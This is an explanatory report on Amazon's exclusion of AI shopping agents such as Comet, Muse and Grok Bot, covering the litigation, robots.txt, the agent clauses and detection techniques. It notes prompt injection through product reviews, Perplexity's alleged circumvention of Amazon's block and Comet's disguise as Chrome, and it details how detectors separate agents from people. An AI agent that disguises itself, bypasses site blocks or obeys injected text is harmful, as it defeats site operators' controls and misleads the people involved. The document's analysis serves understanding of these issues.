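# Amazon's exclusion of outside AI shopping agents, from Perplexity's Comet to Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot

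## AI shopping agents and the dispute with Amazon

An AI shopping agent is software that uses an AI model to search for products, compare them and place orders on a shopper's instructions. Besides recommending a water filter and linking to it, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the store's website, put the filter in the basket and pay. Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies are rolling out such agents. Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reported that in November 2026 some online retailers accepted the agents and others, including Amazon, blocked them.

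Amazon's dispute mainly concerns three products. Comet is a web browser from the startup Perplexity, and its optional Comet Assistant can operate web pages at the user's direction. Muse is a personal agent that Meta announced on September 8, 2026. People write to it in a chat window, and it works on a computer in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Grok Bot comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now publishes under the name SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presented it on August 11 as a team of always-on agents that share a cloud computer. Besides shopping, Muse and Grok Bot handle email and other errands.

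Amazon has sued Perplexity and blocked Muse, and users report that it has also blocked Grok Bot. The dispute is over whether a store may refuse an assistant that its customer has chosen.

### One order, from request to payment

Suppose a shopper wants a replacement water filter for under $40. The shopper types this into the agent's chat window, and an AI model processes the text on the agent maker's servers, without involving the store.

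The agent then opens the store's website in a browser and searches it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely* (2026) quotes the appeals judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity on how Comet does this. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon.com. The browser carries out an instruction, such as clicking or typing a word, the page changes, and the cycle can start again. Amazon has a large influence on this step because it ranks the search results and decides where the advertisements go.

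With each page request, a browser or other program sends a user-agent string, a short text that states what program it is, but the program's maker can put false information in it. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to the Ropes & Gray law firm alert *Tool or Intruder* (2026). AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they mistake text hidden in a web page or message for instructions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, ranked prompt injection as the main new threat to browsers that contain agents, and listed user reviews, which are common on stores' product pages, among the places where it can appear.

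The agents also differ in how they handle the shopper's login. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine, where its Assistant can view and use the shopper's Amazon account, as Retail Brew's *Amazon gets temporary relief from Perplexity’s AI* (2026) explained. Muse runs on a cloud computer, so the login has to be available there. In its launch post, Meta (2026) described secure storage on that computer that lets Muse use a password without seeing it. Grok Bot's cloud computer also keeps logins. Cursor, whose coding tool includes Grok Bot in its top plans, warns users in *Introducing Grok Bot* to treat any login on that computer as available to all of their Bots. In each case the shopper supplies the password and the store checks it, but with Muse and Grok Bot, the maker also holds stored credentials for the account.

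On a store's site, the agent chooses the filter, the quantity and the delivery option, while the store sets the price, the tax and the shipping fee. The shopper may not see any of this as it happens. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon told the court that Comet's Assistant might not select the best price or product for a user, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract.

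Muse pauses for the shopper's approval before a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel, which runs on the same cloud computer, must clear whatever Muse sends to the internet. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that generates a single-use card number and hides the real card details. If the store accepts the payment, it ships the filter. An agent may also be useful after the purchase. One Grok Bot user had a Bot that only handled Amazon returns.

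Search, login, basket and payment run through the store's servers, so the store can stop an order at any of these steps. For example, in TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to buy pet treats from PetSmart. The agent got through PetSmart's multi-step checkout without trouble, but it could not shop on Amazon at all.

### Crawlers, agents and agreed interfaces

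TechRadar attributed that failure to Amazon's robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists the pages that named crawlers should not visit. This can only be part of the explanation, because robots.txt works only if a program's maker chooses to obey it. Otherwise the website also needs a technical block.

A **crawler** is a program that collects web pages in bulk, for a search index or for AI training. It doesn't act for a shopper or buy anything. Websites wrote robots.txt files for crawlers, and Amazon's first moves in 2025 were against them. In August, Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported six new entries in Amazon's robots.txt file. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted them, read them as an attempt to keep Amazon's data out of AI training. Amazon had already listed GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, and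 by November it had also listed ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for ChatGPT (Modern Retail, 2025). News reports call both programs crawlers, but ChatGPT-User is closer to an agent because it fetches a page when somebody has just asked about it. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that websites also sometimes block agents after mistaking them for scrapers.

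Crawlers and agents also differ in their legal position. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorized access to computers, carries criminal penalties and lets injured parties sue. In an earlier case between the data company hiQ and LinkedIn, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which also heard Amazon's case, held that scraping publicly available data is not access "without authorization" under the act. A crawler that stays on public product pages benefits from this holding, but an agent that signs in to a customer's account goes behind a password and needs another defence.

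A **local browser agent**, such as the Comet Assistant, works inside a browser on the user's own device. Its requests reach Amazon from that device, and without a distinctive user-agent string they look much like the customer's own clicks, which makes the agent hard to detect. Sending requests from the user's device also gave Perplexity its best legal argument. According to Ropes & Gray's alert, the user's browser communicated with Amazon at all times and Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The Ninth Circuit therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. It reached the same result under the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), California's counterpart to the CFAA.

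**Cloud-hosted agents.** A cloud-hosted agent contacts the store from a browser on its maker's servers. Muse and Grok Bot both work this way and can keep running after the shopper closes the app. Running on the maker's servers could weaken the defence that succeeded for Comet. Cooley's lawyers warn that agents which do not use the customer's computer as a relay carry more risk, and the court left the question open. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, argues that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use against Muse because Muse had no user-agent name to put in robots.txt and "the CFAA was gone". The point about robots.txt fits the facts, but the claim about the CFAA goes too far, since the judges ruled on Comet's design and Muse has a different one. The Conditions of Use are Amazon's contract with its customers, and they now include rules for agents,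 such as a requirement to identify themselves.

**Agreed interfaces.** An agent can also buy through a channel the retailer has built for it. On October 13, 2026, Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other merchants, opened such a channel, Shop MCP, to more agents. According to 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese account of the whole dispute, compatible agents can search more than a billion products there, fill a basket and check out with Shopify's own payment service. Because the retailer decides in advance which agents to admit and on what terms, it does not have to detect them, and the question of unauthorized access hardly arises.

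These labels fit individual purchases better than products, because the same agent can use more than one route. According to Cursor's notice, Grok Bot uses ready-made connections where they exist and a browser everywhere else. Muse can also open a browser on one site, while Meta works with Shopify on another route. Amazon objects to the browser route, in which an agent visits a site without an agreement.

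### The course of the dispute

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in its store about a year before suing the startup. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released its Comet browser. Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, according to the docket in Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a court order restraining Perplexity while the lawsuit continued. The court had suspended it by April 2, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), and the Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) it in August. Amazon then asked the full court to rehear the matter, on August 18 according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused. Ten days after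 the refusal, Amazon blocked Muse, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 21, 2025 | Report that Amazon has added six more AI crawlers to its robots.txt | Modern Retail |
| November 4, 2025 | Amazon sues Perplexity over Comet | Law360 |
| November 21, 2025 | Report that Amazon's robots.txt now also names ChatGPT-User | Modern Retail |
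| March 9, 2026 | A federal district court grants Amazon a preliminary injunction | Cooley |
| August 4, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit vacates the injunction and returns the case to the district court | Cooley |
| August 11, 2026 | xAI launches Grok Bot | SpaceXAI |
| September 8, 2026 | Meta announces Muse | Axios |
| September 10, 2026 | The Ninth Circuit denies Amazon a rehearing | MediaPost |
| September 20, 2026 | Amazon blocks Muse | Bishop |
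| October 15, 2026 | Users report that Amazon is blocking Grok Bot | 凤凰网 |

Amazon blocked Muse 25 days before the first reports that it had blocked Grok Bot. Some accounts reverse the order, perhaps because Grok Bot is four weeks older. Amazon confirmed the Muse block and gave its reasons in a statement, but the evidence for the Grok Bot block comes from users' posts. One user published a screenshot of a warning that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent broke terms the user had accepted.

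In August, the appeals court lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win on the two computer-access laws, but it allowed the lawsuit to continue. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, writes that the court dismissed the case, which is a second common error.

### The store's consent and the customer's

Amazon maintains that a shopping agent needs its consent as well as the customer's. In its statement on Muse, as Deutscher quotes it, Amazon asks that applications which buy from other businesses "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The company compares agents with food delivery apps, which usually make arrangements with restaurants, and with online travel agencies, which do the same with airlines.

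Perplexity told the appeals court that an agent shopping on Amazon at a user's direction acts no differently from a person visiting the site with a web browser. Stores are not normally expected to approve each browser their customers use. The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, likewise argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

Much depends on whether an agent resembles a browser or an intermediary business, and the three products are not all alike in this respect. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine and is close to a browser. Muse keeps the shopper's login on Meta's servers and sends its requests from there, so Amazon's comparison with a delivery app is stronger. The comparison is still loose, because a delivery app takes over the delivery, whereas Amazon can still ship an agent's order to its own customer as usual.

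The Ninth Circuit did not settle the general question. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's post, worries that if websites can put up contractual barriers at will, ordinary people may break rules they never thought to look up. But he also notes that Amazon had made its refusal plain, and that server operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, even if they tend to claim more than they need. He adds that if the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, Amazon might bring its next legal claim against the user.

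## Amazon's written rules for outside agents

Amazon's terms of service already contained rules for agents when the appeals judges noted that the company could still regulate access through those terms. Amazon had also been adding AI companies' programs to its robots.txt file, and in March 2026 it added agent rules to its agreement with merchants. The terms of service apply to people who use the site and the merchant agreement applies to sellers, while the robots.txt file is not binding.

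### The robots.txt file

A website's operator places robots.txt at a fixed address, directly after the site's domain name, so that a crawler can read it before fetching anything else. Each entry gives a crawler's name and the pages it should leave alone. An invented shop might write:

```
User-agent: ExampleShopBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

The single slash matches every page, so the first entry is a request for ExampleShopBot to stay off the whole site. The asterisk stands for any crawler without its own entry, and the request to those crawlers in the second entry covers only the checkout pages.

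If ExampleShopBot visits anyway, the shop's server sends it the page as usual, because the server does not check robots.txt before it answers a request. The IETF's *RFC 9309*, the internet standard for these files, describes the rules as something crawlers are "requested to honor" and "not a form of access authorization". An entry also works only if the crawler uses its real name, and some bots try to hide what they are doing, as Calvano (2025) points out in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*.

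Many AI companies publish a separate bot name for each job. Anthropic has ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot, for example, and OpenAI has a similar set. Separate names let a website keep its pages out of AI training and still appear in an AI company's search results.

Amazon's list grew quickly in 2025. By about July it named programs from Anthropic and Perplexity, as well as Google's experimental browsing agent, Project Mariner, according to a report in The Information cited by Modern Retail. Amazon added six more entries in August, including crawlers from Meta, Google, Huawei and the French AI company Mistral. In November, Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) confirmed that the list included OAI-SearchBot, which supplies OpenAI's search engine, as well as ChatGPT-User. GPTBot was already listed, so the list now covered the bots OpenAI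 uses for training, search and live lookups.

In August 2025 Modern Retail checked the files of two other large retailers, Walmart and eBay, and found no similar changes against AI bots. Shopify had added a warning to its merchants' files in July, but the warning named no company. Shopify instead required agents that buy for people to include a human review step, and it directed their developers to its own checkout technology.

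Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted Amazon's changes, thought they came too late to stop AI training because the datasets behind ChatGPT and other models already contained Amazon's data. A robots.txt entry can't remove data that has already been copied. It could matter more for live lookups, because prices and stock change and old copies soon become useless to shoppers. OpenAI's economic researchers estimated that ChatGPT receives about 50 million shopping-related queries a day.

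### Crawler rules and visits for one customer

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a program fetches a page for one person who has just asked for it. OpenAI writes that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its visits. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that OpenAI had removed wording that applied robots.txt to all three of its programs. Google likewise states that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". These include Google-Agent, the name under which Project Mariner now visits websites. Search Engine Journal explains that Google sees a visit by its agent as similar to a visit in Chrome, which fetches the address a person types regardless of robots.txt.

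Perplexity takes this view of Perplexity-User, but Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file. Amazon's entries against Anthropic's bots should therefore work if Anthropic keeps its word, while those against ChatGPT-User and Project Mariner may have no effect. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT-User visited forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it by name.

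The robots.txt file is even less effective against Comet, because Comet's requests carry Google Chrome's user-agent string, so Amazon has no separate name to list. The file also can't make the distinction that matters most in this dispute, between a program visiting for one customer and the same program copying the catalogue. An entry can specify a program and a set of pages, but not the purpose of a visit. A website can set different rules for the two purposes only if the AI company uses a different name for each.

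The entries give public notice of Amazon's wishes and keep out any company that chooses to comply. Amazon offers other websites the same kind of control by explaining to their owners how to manage visits from Amazonbot and two related programs.

### The agent clauses in the Conditions of Use

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), unlike robots.txt, can have consequences for a customer who breaks them. The conditions define an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or an organization. The definition doesn't mention AI, so read literally, it could cover a browser extension that tries coupon codes at checkout.

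Amazon requires agents to identify themselves in every web request. The maker must put "Agent/" and the agent's name in the user-agent string; Amazon's example is Agent/AmazonAgent. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity alleges that Comet falsely identified itself as Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, replies that browsers have long used each other's names in their strings. Websites often look for a familiar name in the string and switch off features when they don't find one. For this reason, Chrome's string includes the names Mozilla and Safari, while the smaller browser Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string.

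This history explains why Perplexity might want Comet to look like Chrome, but it only partly answers Amazon. The clause calls for an addition to the string, so Perplexity could keep the Chrome wording and add a label for the Assistant. The label should appear only on requests from the Assistant, which would take some care because the customer uses the same browser.

The next clause forbids an agent from hiding what it is, for instance by mimicking the speed or pattern of human keystrokes or page navigation. This probably bans disguise, such as irregular pauses added to make typing look human, rather than all clicking and typing, since an agent in a browser has no other way to use pages that Amazon designed for people. Amazon doesn't say how it distinguishes ordinary operation from imitation.

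The same clause prohibits agents from bypassing or completing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. It does not prohibit an agent from pausing so that the customer can solve the puzzle. A customer who has closed the app and left a cloud-hosted agent to work alone would have to come back to do so.

Agents must also "respond truthfully to any question or prompt" meant to establish whether a human or a computer is present. This would apply, for example, to a prompt for visitors to confirm that they are human.

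The last technical requirement forbids agents from getting around any measure that blocks or limits them. The section also reserves Amazon's right to impose such measures at its "sole discretion" and bars an agent from Amazon's services altogether once Amazon has asked it to stay away. Amazon doesn't have to give a reason or show that the agent broke another rule.

All of these clauses appear in the version of the Conditions dated May 30, 2025, and may be older, so Amazon wrote them before it discovered Comet's agent that summer. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) wrote that Amazon cited the agent terms to Perplexity in early August 2025, shortly after it first noticed the agent in its store.

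Amazon issued a new version of the Conditions on August 14, 2026, ten days after the appeals ruling. Amazon did not mention the agent section when it pointed out changes to customers, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026), and the requirements quoted in the article are the same as before. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), an archive of successive versions, shows the identification rule in a copy from September 14, six days before Amazon blocked Muse.

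### Whom the Conditions bind

The Conditions clearly bind the customer. Amazon treats use of its services as agreement, with no signature required and no way to opt out. The agent terms apply to anyone who uses or allows an agent, and another clause makes account holders responsible for everything that happens under their account. Amazon can also cancel orders and close accounts at its discretion. A shopper who lets an unlabelled agent use Amazon therefore risks the whole account, even if the shopper doesn't know what user-agent string the agent sends.

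It is less clear whether the terms bind the agent's maker. The terms also apply to anyone who "enables" an agent to use Amazon's services, which seems to describe Perplexity or Meta, and Kaba told Perplexity that it had breached the Conditions. But a company has to accept a contract in some way to become a party to it, and being described in the contract is not enough. Under Amazon's terms, a company accepts by using Amazon's services.

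In November 2024 Perplexity was an Amazon customer itself, because its "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Kaba. With Comet, orders go through the shopper's own account and browser. The Ninth Circuit's view that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers makes it harder to argue that Perplexity accepts the Conditions with each visit, although the judges were interpreting computer-access laws, not this contract. That argument applies more naturally to the maker of a cloud-hosted agent, whose own servers connect to Amazon's store.

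Amazon could also rely on the opening of the Conditions, where customers agree on behalf of their household and "others who use any Amazon Service under your account". Those others might include an agent's maker, but this argument seems weak because a shopper normally has no authority to accept a contract on Meta's behalf.

Educated Guesswork objects to the whole approach, arguing that if a store's terms can dictate how a customer's software behaves, the store could also forbid ad blockers and sue a browser company that builds one in. The article would let users choose their software and not hold the maker responsible for that choice. The ad blocker comparison is fair for control over the page, but it fits less well when an agent places orders, because an ad blocker changes what the customer sees without committing them to buy anything.

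Since August 14, 2026, the Conditions have also required private arbitration for most disputes between Amazon and its customers. PPC Land points out that a single arbitrator would decide a dispute over a customer's use of an agent, and the decision would set no precedent. Other shoppers might therefore learn little about what the agent clauses mean, even if Amazon enforced them against customers. Whether Amazon can sue an agent's maker for breaking the clauses is a separate legal question.

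### The rules for merchants' software

Merchants who sell through Amazon have their own contract, the Business Solutions Agreement. On February 17, 2026, Amazon announced that it would add rules for agents to it from March 4. According to Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* (2026), AI agents must identify themselves as automated systems, follow a new Agent Policy and stop using Amazon's services if the company asks. Amazon may also restrict their access "in certain instances", which the announcement does not define. Merchants accept the changes by continuing to sell.

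These duties resemble the ones in the Conditions of Use, but they apply to software that merchants use, such as programs that adjust prices, track stock or run advertisements. EcommerceBytes (2026) notes that the rules cover automated tools in general, including those without AI. The title of EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* (2026) is too strong, since a tool can keep working if it follows the policy and Amazon does not object. The article itself is more careful. It says that the agent rules are in Section 19 of the agreement and that Section 4.2 bans using Amazon's materials to train or improve AI models.

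Merchants quickly asked which software the rules covered. One asked about software it used to collect new orders and send back tracking numbers, and another about GETIDA, a service that helps sellers get reimbursements from Amazon. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) found no official answer about GETIDA and no indication of how much automation makes a program an agent.

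EcomCrew tells merchants that a tool's provider is responsible for compliance. Merchants should be cautious about relying on this, because Amazon's agreement is with the seller or the business the seller represents. A provider's tool could therefore put a merchant in breach.

The seller agreement does not govern Comet or Muse when they shop for a customer. If a merchant asked Muse to buy printer paper on Amazon, the Conditions of Use would apply to that order, as for any other shopper. Merchants and shoppers also have different alternatives to the browser. Amazon offers merchants the Selling Partner API, an official interface for exchanging data with their software. It also has an interface for affiliates, who earn commissions by sending it customers, but Educated Guesswork notes that that interface's terms forbid apps that emulate Amazon's own shopping app.

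### What a compliant agent would gain

Suppose a startup's shopping agent follows every rule. It puts Agent/ExampleShopper in each request, answers truthfully when Amazon asks whether it is human, and waits for the customer whenever a CAPTCHA appears. Amazon can recognize the agent with a simple text search, and may let it in, limit it to some pages, or turn it away. If Amazon turns it away, the startup may not try another route. The Conditions contain no standard an agent could meet to gain access, and no procedure for appealing a refusal.

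Even an agent that Amazon tolerated could conflict with an older part of the same contract. The customer's licence to use Amazon excludes "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices", along with the use of robots and similar tools to gather data. An agent that compares water filters has to collect this information, and usually sends it to an AI model on its maker's servers. The newer agent terms do not explicitly allow this, though Amazon might argue that they do.

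Compliance would still have some value. Amazon could not accuse the startup of concealment, which was a large part of its case against Perplexity, and the startup's customers would be less likely to break the Conditions unknowingly. It might also lead to negotiations. Kaba wrote that transparency "facilitates dialogue" and that Amazon invites AI companies to talk. In the autumn of 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was already talking to makers of shopping agents and expected to "find ways to partner".

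Perplexity had reason to doubt that identifying its agent would be enough to gain access. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be authorized to use the store. By Kaba's account, Perplexity had earlier promised to keep its agents out until the two companies agreed on terms. Both accounts suggest that an agent needed a deal with Amazon to get in, and that identification alone would mainly have made it easier to block. Identification would also have spared Amazon the cost of tracing Comet's activity, which Kaba complained about.

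The identification rule also burdens honest companies most, because anybody can leave out the label or copy another program's. The internet company Cloudflare promotes a system called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests that an impostor cannot forge. Amazon's terms require only the text label. Signatures would let Amazon identify agents more reliably, but it could still block them.

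An agent's name is much more useful on a website that wants agents to visit. On November 17, 2026, Google published a technical guide for site owners who want to make sure Google-Agent can reach their pages. Amazon could give makers a similar reason to label their agents by publishing the conditions on which it would admit them.

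## How Amazon detects and stops an agent

When an agent doesn't identify itself, a store has to infer from other evidence whether a person or a program is using its pages. Amazon does not publish its methods. The fullest public account comes from its legal papers against Perplexity, which describe one episode in August 2025. Academic tests on experimental websites show more about how detection can work, but not which techniques Amazon uses.

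A store can collect evidence of an agent on its own servers and in the visitor's browser. The servers record details of every request, such as the user-agent string and the network address. Scripts in the store's pages can report on the device and on how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks.

### Strings and network addresses

A store uses the user-agent string to infer which program sent a request. An agent's name in the string is fairly good evidence of an agent, since few human shoppers would send one, but an ordinary Chrome string is much weaker evidence of a human. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that many agents run in browsers built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and have generic strings.

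A store can check the user-agent string against how the program connects. When a program opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recounts how earlier researchers used mismatches between the string and the connection to expose bots that claimed to be browsers but connected like much simpler programs. The check is less useful against an agent in a real browser. Comet is built on Chromium, so its connections probably look much like Chrome's.

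Every request also comes from a network address, and a store can look up whether the address belongs to a home internet provider or a data centre. Few people shop from a data centre, so a data-centre address suggests that the visitor is a program. Some companies publish the addresses their programs use so that websites can verify that a request came from those programs. Amazon publishes the addresses of its own search crawler, along with an example of the crawler's user-agent string.

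Address checks can mistake a person for a program in a data centre if the person uses a VPN, a service that relays traffic through its own servers. They can also miss some scrapers that send their traffic through home connections, which Educated Guesswork says can make blocking by address impractical.

### Browser fingerprints

Scripts on a web page can read the visitor's screen resolution, time zone, fonts, number of processor cores and other similar details. Together these make up a browser fingerprint, which a store can compare with the fingerprints of known agents.

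Wang and colleagues built a website to test this. Seven agents, including Comet, each made 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or post in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to distinguish the agents from each other and from the students. Using only browser fingerprints, it reached an F1 score of 0.82. This score combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect.

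The two cloud-hosted agents stood out because they ran on unusual machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font. Manus, an agent from Meta, reported the same type of Linux computer on almost 97% of its visits. Most of the local agents reported details of the computer they ran on, and three of them had identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Comet was easier to identify because its fonts differed slightly from those of the other local agents.

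A fingerprint can also misidentify a visitor, because two people with the same laptop model may have very similar fingerprints. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent in this test, but the researchers warn that this may well happen in practice.

### Movement and timing

Behaviour gave much clearer results, and the classifier scored above 0.999 using behaviour alone. The students moved the mouse along continuous, curved paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they were about to click. The students typed slowly and unevenly, whereas Comet pasted whole pieces of text into a field and Manus typed with little more than a millisecond between keys.

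That score depended on training the classifier on the same tasks it was tested on. When the researchers trained it on flights and forums and tested it on shopping, its score fell to 0.74, or 0.97 with browser fingerprints added. The score also counts confusing one agent with another as an error, so a store that only wants to separate agents from people might do better.

Detection also takes time. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and most agents finished a task within three minutes. In a separate test of six agents, Kang and colleagues identified every visitor type correctly from complete visits, but after three requests their F1 score was only a little above 0.6. A store that wants to stop an agent before it reaches the customer's account may therefore have to act on weak evidence.

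Such a detector could misclassify some human shoppers as agents. A password manager fills in a form instantly, a shopper on a phone has no mouse pointer, and a blind shopper may move through a page entirely by keyboard. The students in the first test were too narrow a group to show how often this would happen.

As part of their experiment in *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI models 450 shopping tasks on Amazon.com and used their own script to record the models' actions. They could usually tell from timing and clicks which model was in control, although they assumed from the start that the visitor was an agent. Recognizing a model absent from the training data was much harder. The results also depended on the software that connected the model to the browser, so a store would need fresh examples as new agents and versions appeared.

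### Human-verification challenges

A CAPTCHA is a more direct test. The store gives the visitor a puzzle and infers from a correct answer that a person is there. This inference has become less reliable because agents' AI models can solve some of the puzzles. A customer can also solve one and then hand the browser back to the agent. Failing the puzzle doesn't prove that the visitor is an agent, since people with poor eyesight may struggle with puzzles made of pictures.

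Amazon's rule against agents completing CAPTCHAs partly makes up for the weakness of the test, but only with agents whose makers follow it.

### Local and cloud-hosted agents

A local browser agent such as Comet is hard to single out because all its requests to Amazon come from the customer's own browser. According to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), when the customer logs in, Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser returns on later visits so that Amazon recognizes the customer.

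Amazon therefore receives the same cookie from the customer's usual computer and home IP address, whether the customer or the Assistant is clicking. The two can also take turns within one visit. Amazon may be able to tell from behaviour when the Assistant takes over, but not from the browser's fingerprint alone. Blocking every visitor with Comet's fingerprint would also turn away Comet users who were shopping without the Assistant.

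A cloud-hosted agent leaves more evidence at the network level. Its requests come from its maker's servers or a cloud provider's, and many customers' agents may run on nearly identical machines. A store that identifies the servers' IP addresses can block all of these agents at once. It may also notice that a customer who normally logs in from home is now logging in from a data centre.

This advantage does not guarantee detection. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tools, only Manus was unable to complete its tasks. Manus was already on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because it identified itself. ChatGPT Agent, running in the cloud, finished its tasks even though Cloudflare blocked some of its requests. Amazon may well have better tools than Cloudflare's free ones.

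On a test website, Cloudflare also blocked requests from Perplexity's servers that were not part of Comet's task, while Comet kept working from the researchers' computers. According to the court record, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The test does not contradict this because the website was not Amazon's, but it shows that blocking a company's servers may not stop its local agent.

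### The 2025 contest over Comet

Perplexity released Comet on July 9, 2025, at first only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Amazon noticed agent activity in its store and complained to Perplexity on August 4. According to Amazon's court complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, "numerous" engineers and other skilled employees analysed network traffic and browser data to separate the agent's "browser fingerprint" from ordinary customer activity.

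On August 19, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of private customer accounts. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes the barrier as a block on Comet's digital fingerprint. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around it. Kaba, writing for Amazon, says the company had to repeat its tracing and blocking when Perplexity circumvented its measures.

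The short interval fits Amazon's claim that the update was a deliberate response but does not prove it. Kaba's letter does not explain what the barrier checked or what the update changed. According to the complaint, a Perplexity executive denied in August that Comet was "agentic". Amazon says that in September Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, did not deny that Comet was using the store without identifying itself.

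Amazon also alleges that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. The complaint says that Comet departed from industry standards because other browsers with AI agents send unique identifying strings. Wang and colleagues found that agents' strings are often generic, which casts doubt on that claim, although they tested the agents after Amazon sued.

Amazon had another reason to look for automated visitors. Its advertisers pay for ads that people see, and according to the complaint, Amazon must filter out views by agents before billing advertisers. Amazon can tolerate more mistakes from this filter than from a block. If the filter mistakes a person for an agent, Amazon loses payment for an ad view, whereas blocking that person may lose it an order.

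Less is publicly known about how Amazon detects Muse. Kitson (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* that people who try to use Muse on Amazon receive an automatic message about unauthorized access. Amazon can therefore recognize Muse on at least some visits. The network addresses of Meta's servers would be an obvious signal, but Amazon has not confirmed that it uses them.

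### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can stop more people than agents when agents are rare. Suppose agents place 0.4% of a store's 1,000,000 orders, and the store's detector catches 95% of agent orders and wrongly flags 1% of orders from people (both detector rates are invented for this example). If the store blocks every flagged order, it stops 3,800 orders from agents and 9,960 from people.

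| Who places the order | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3,800 | 200 | 4,000 |
| People | 9,960 | 986,040 | 996,000 |
| All | 13,760 | 986,240 | 1,000,000 |

The store stops nearly all the agents, but 72% of the orders it stops come from people. To stop no more people than agents, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.38%. The mistakes would also affect some customers more than others, since somebody who always shops through a VPN or with a screen reader might be blocked repeatedly.

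The near-perfect academic scores do not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. Wang and colleagues tested on a fifth of their data, which included only about 109 visits by students. Even if a detector makes no mistakes in 109 visits, its true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. The same 56 students supplied all the visits, which adds to the uncertainty.

A store could ask flagged customers to confirm their orders instead of blocking them. This would save many of the 9,960 orders, but it would also let many agents through, because the customers using them can confirm orders too. Confirmation is more useful against a thief who controls an account than against an agent the customer has chosen.

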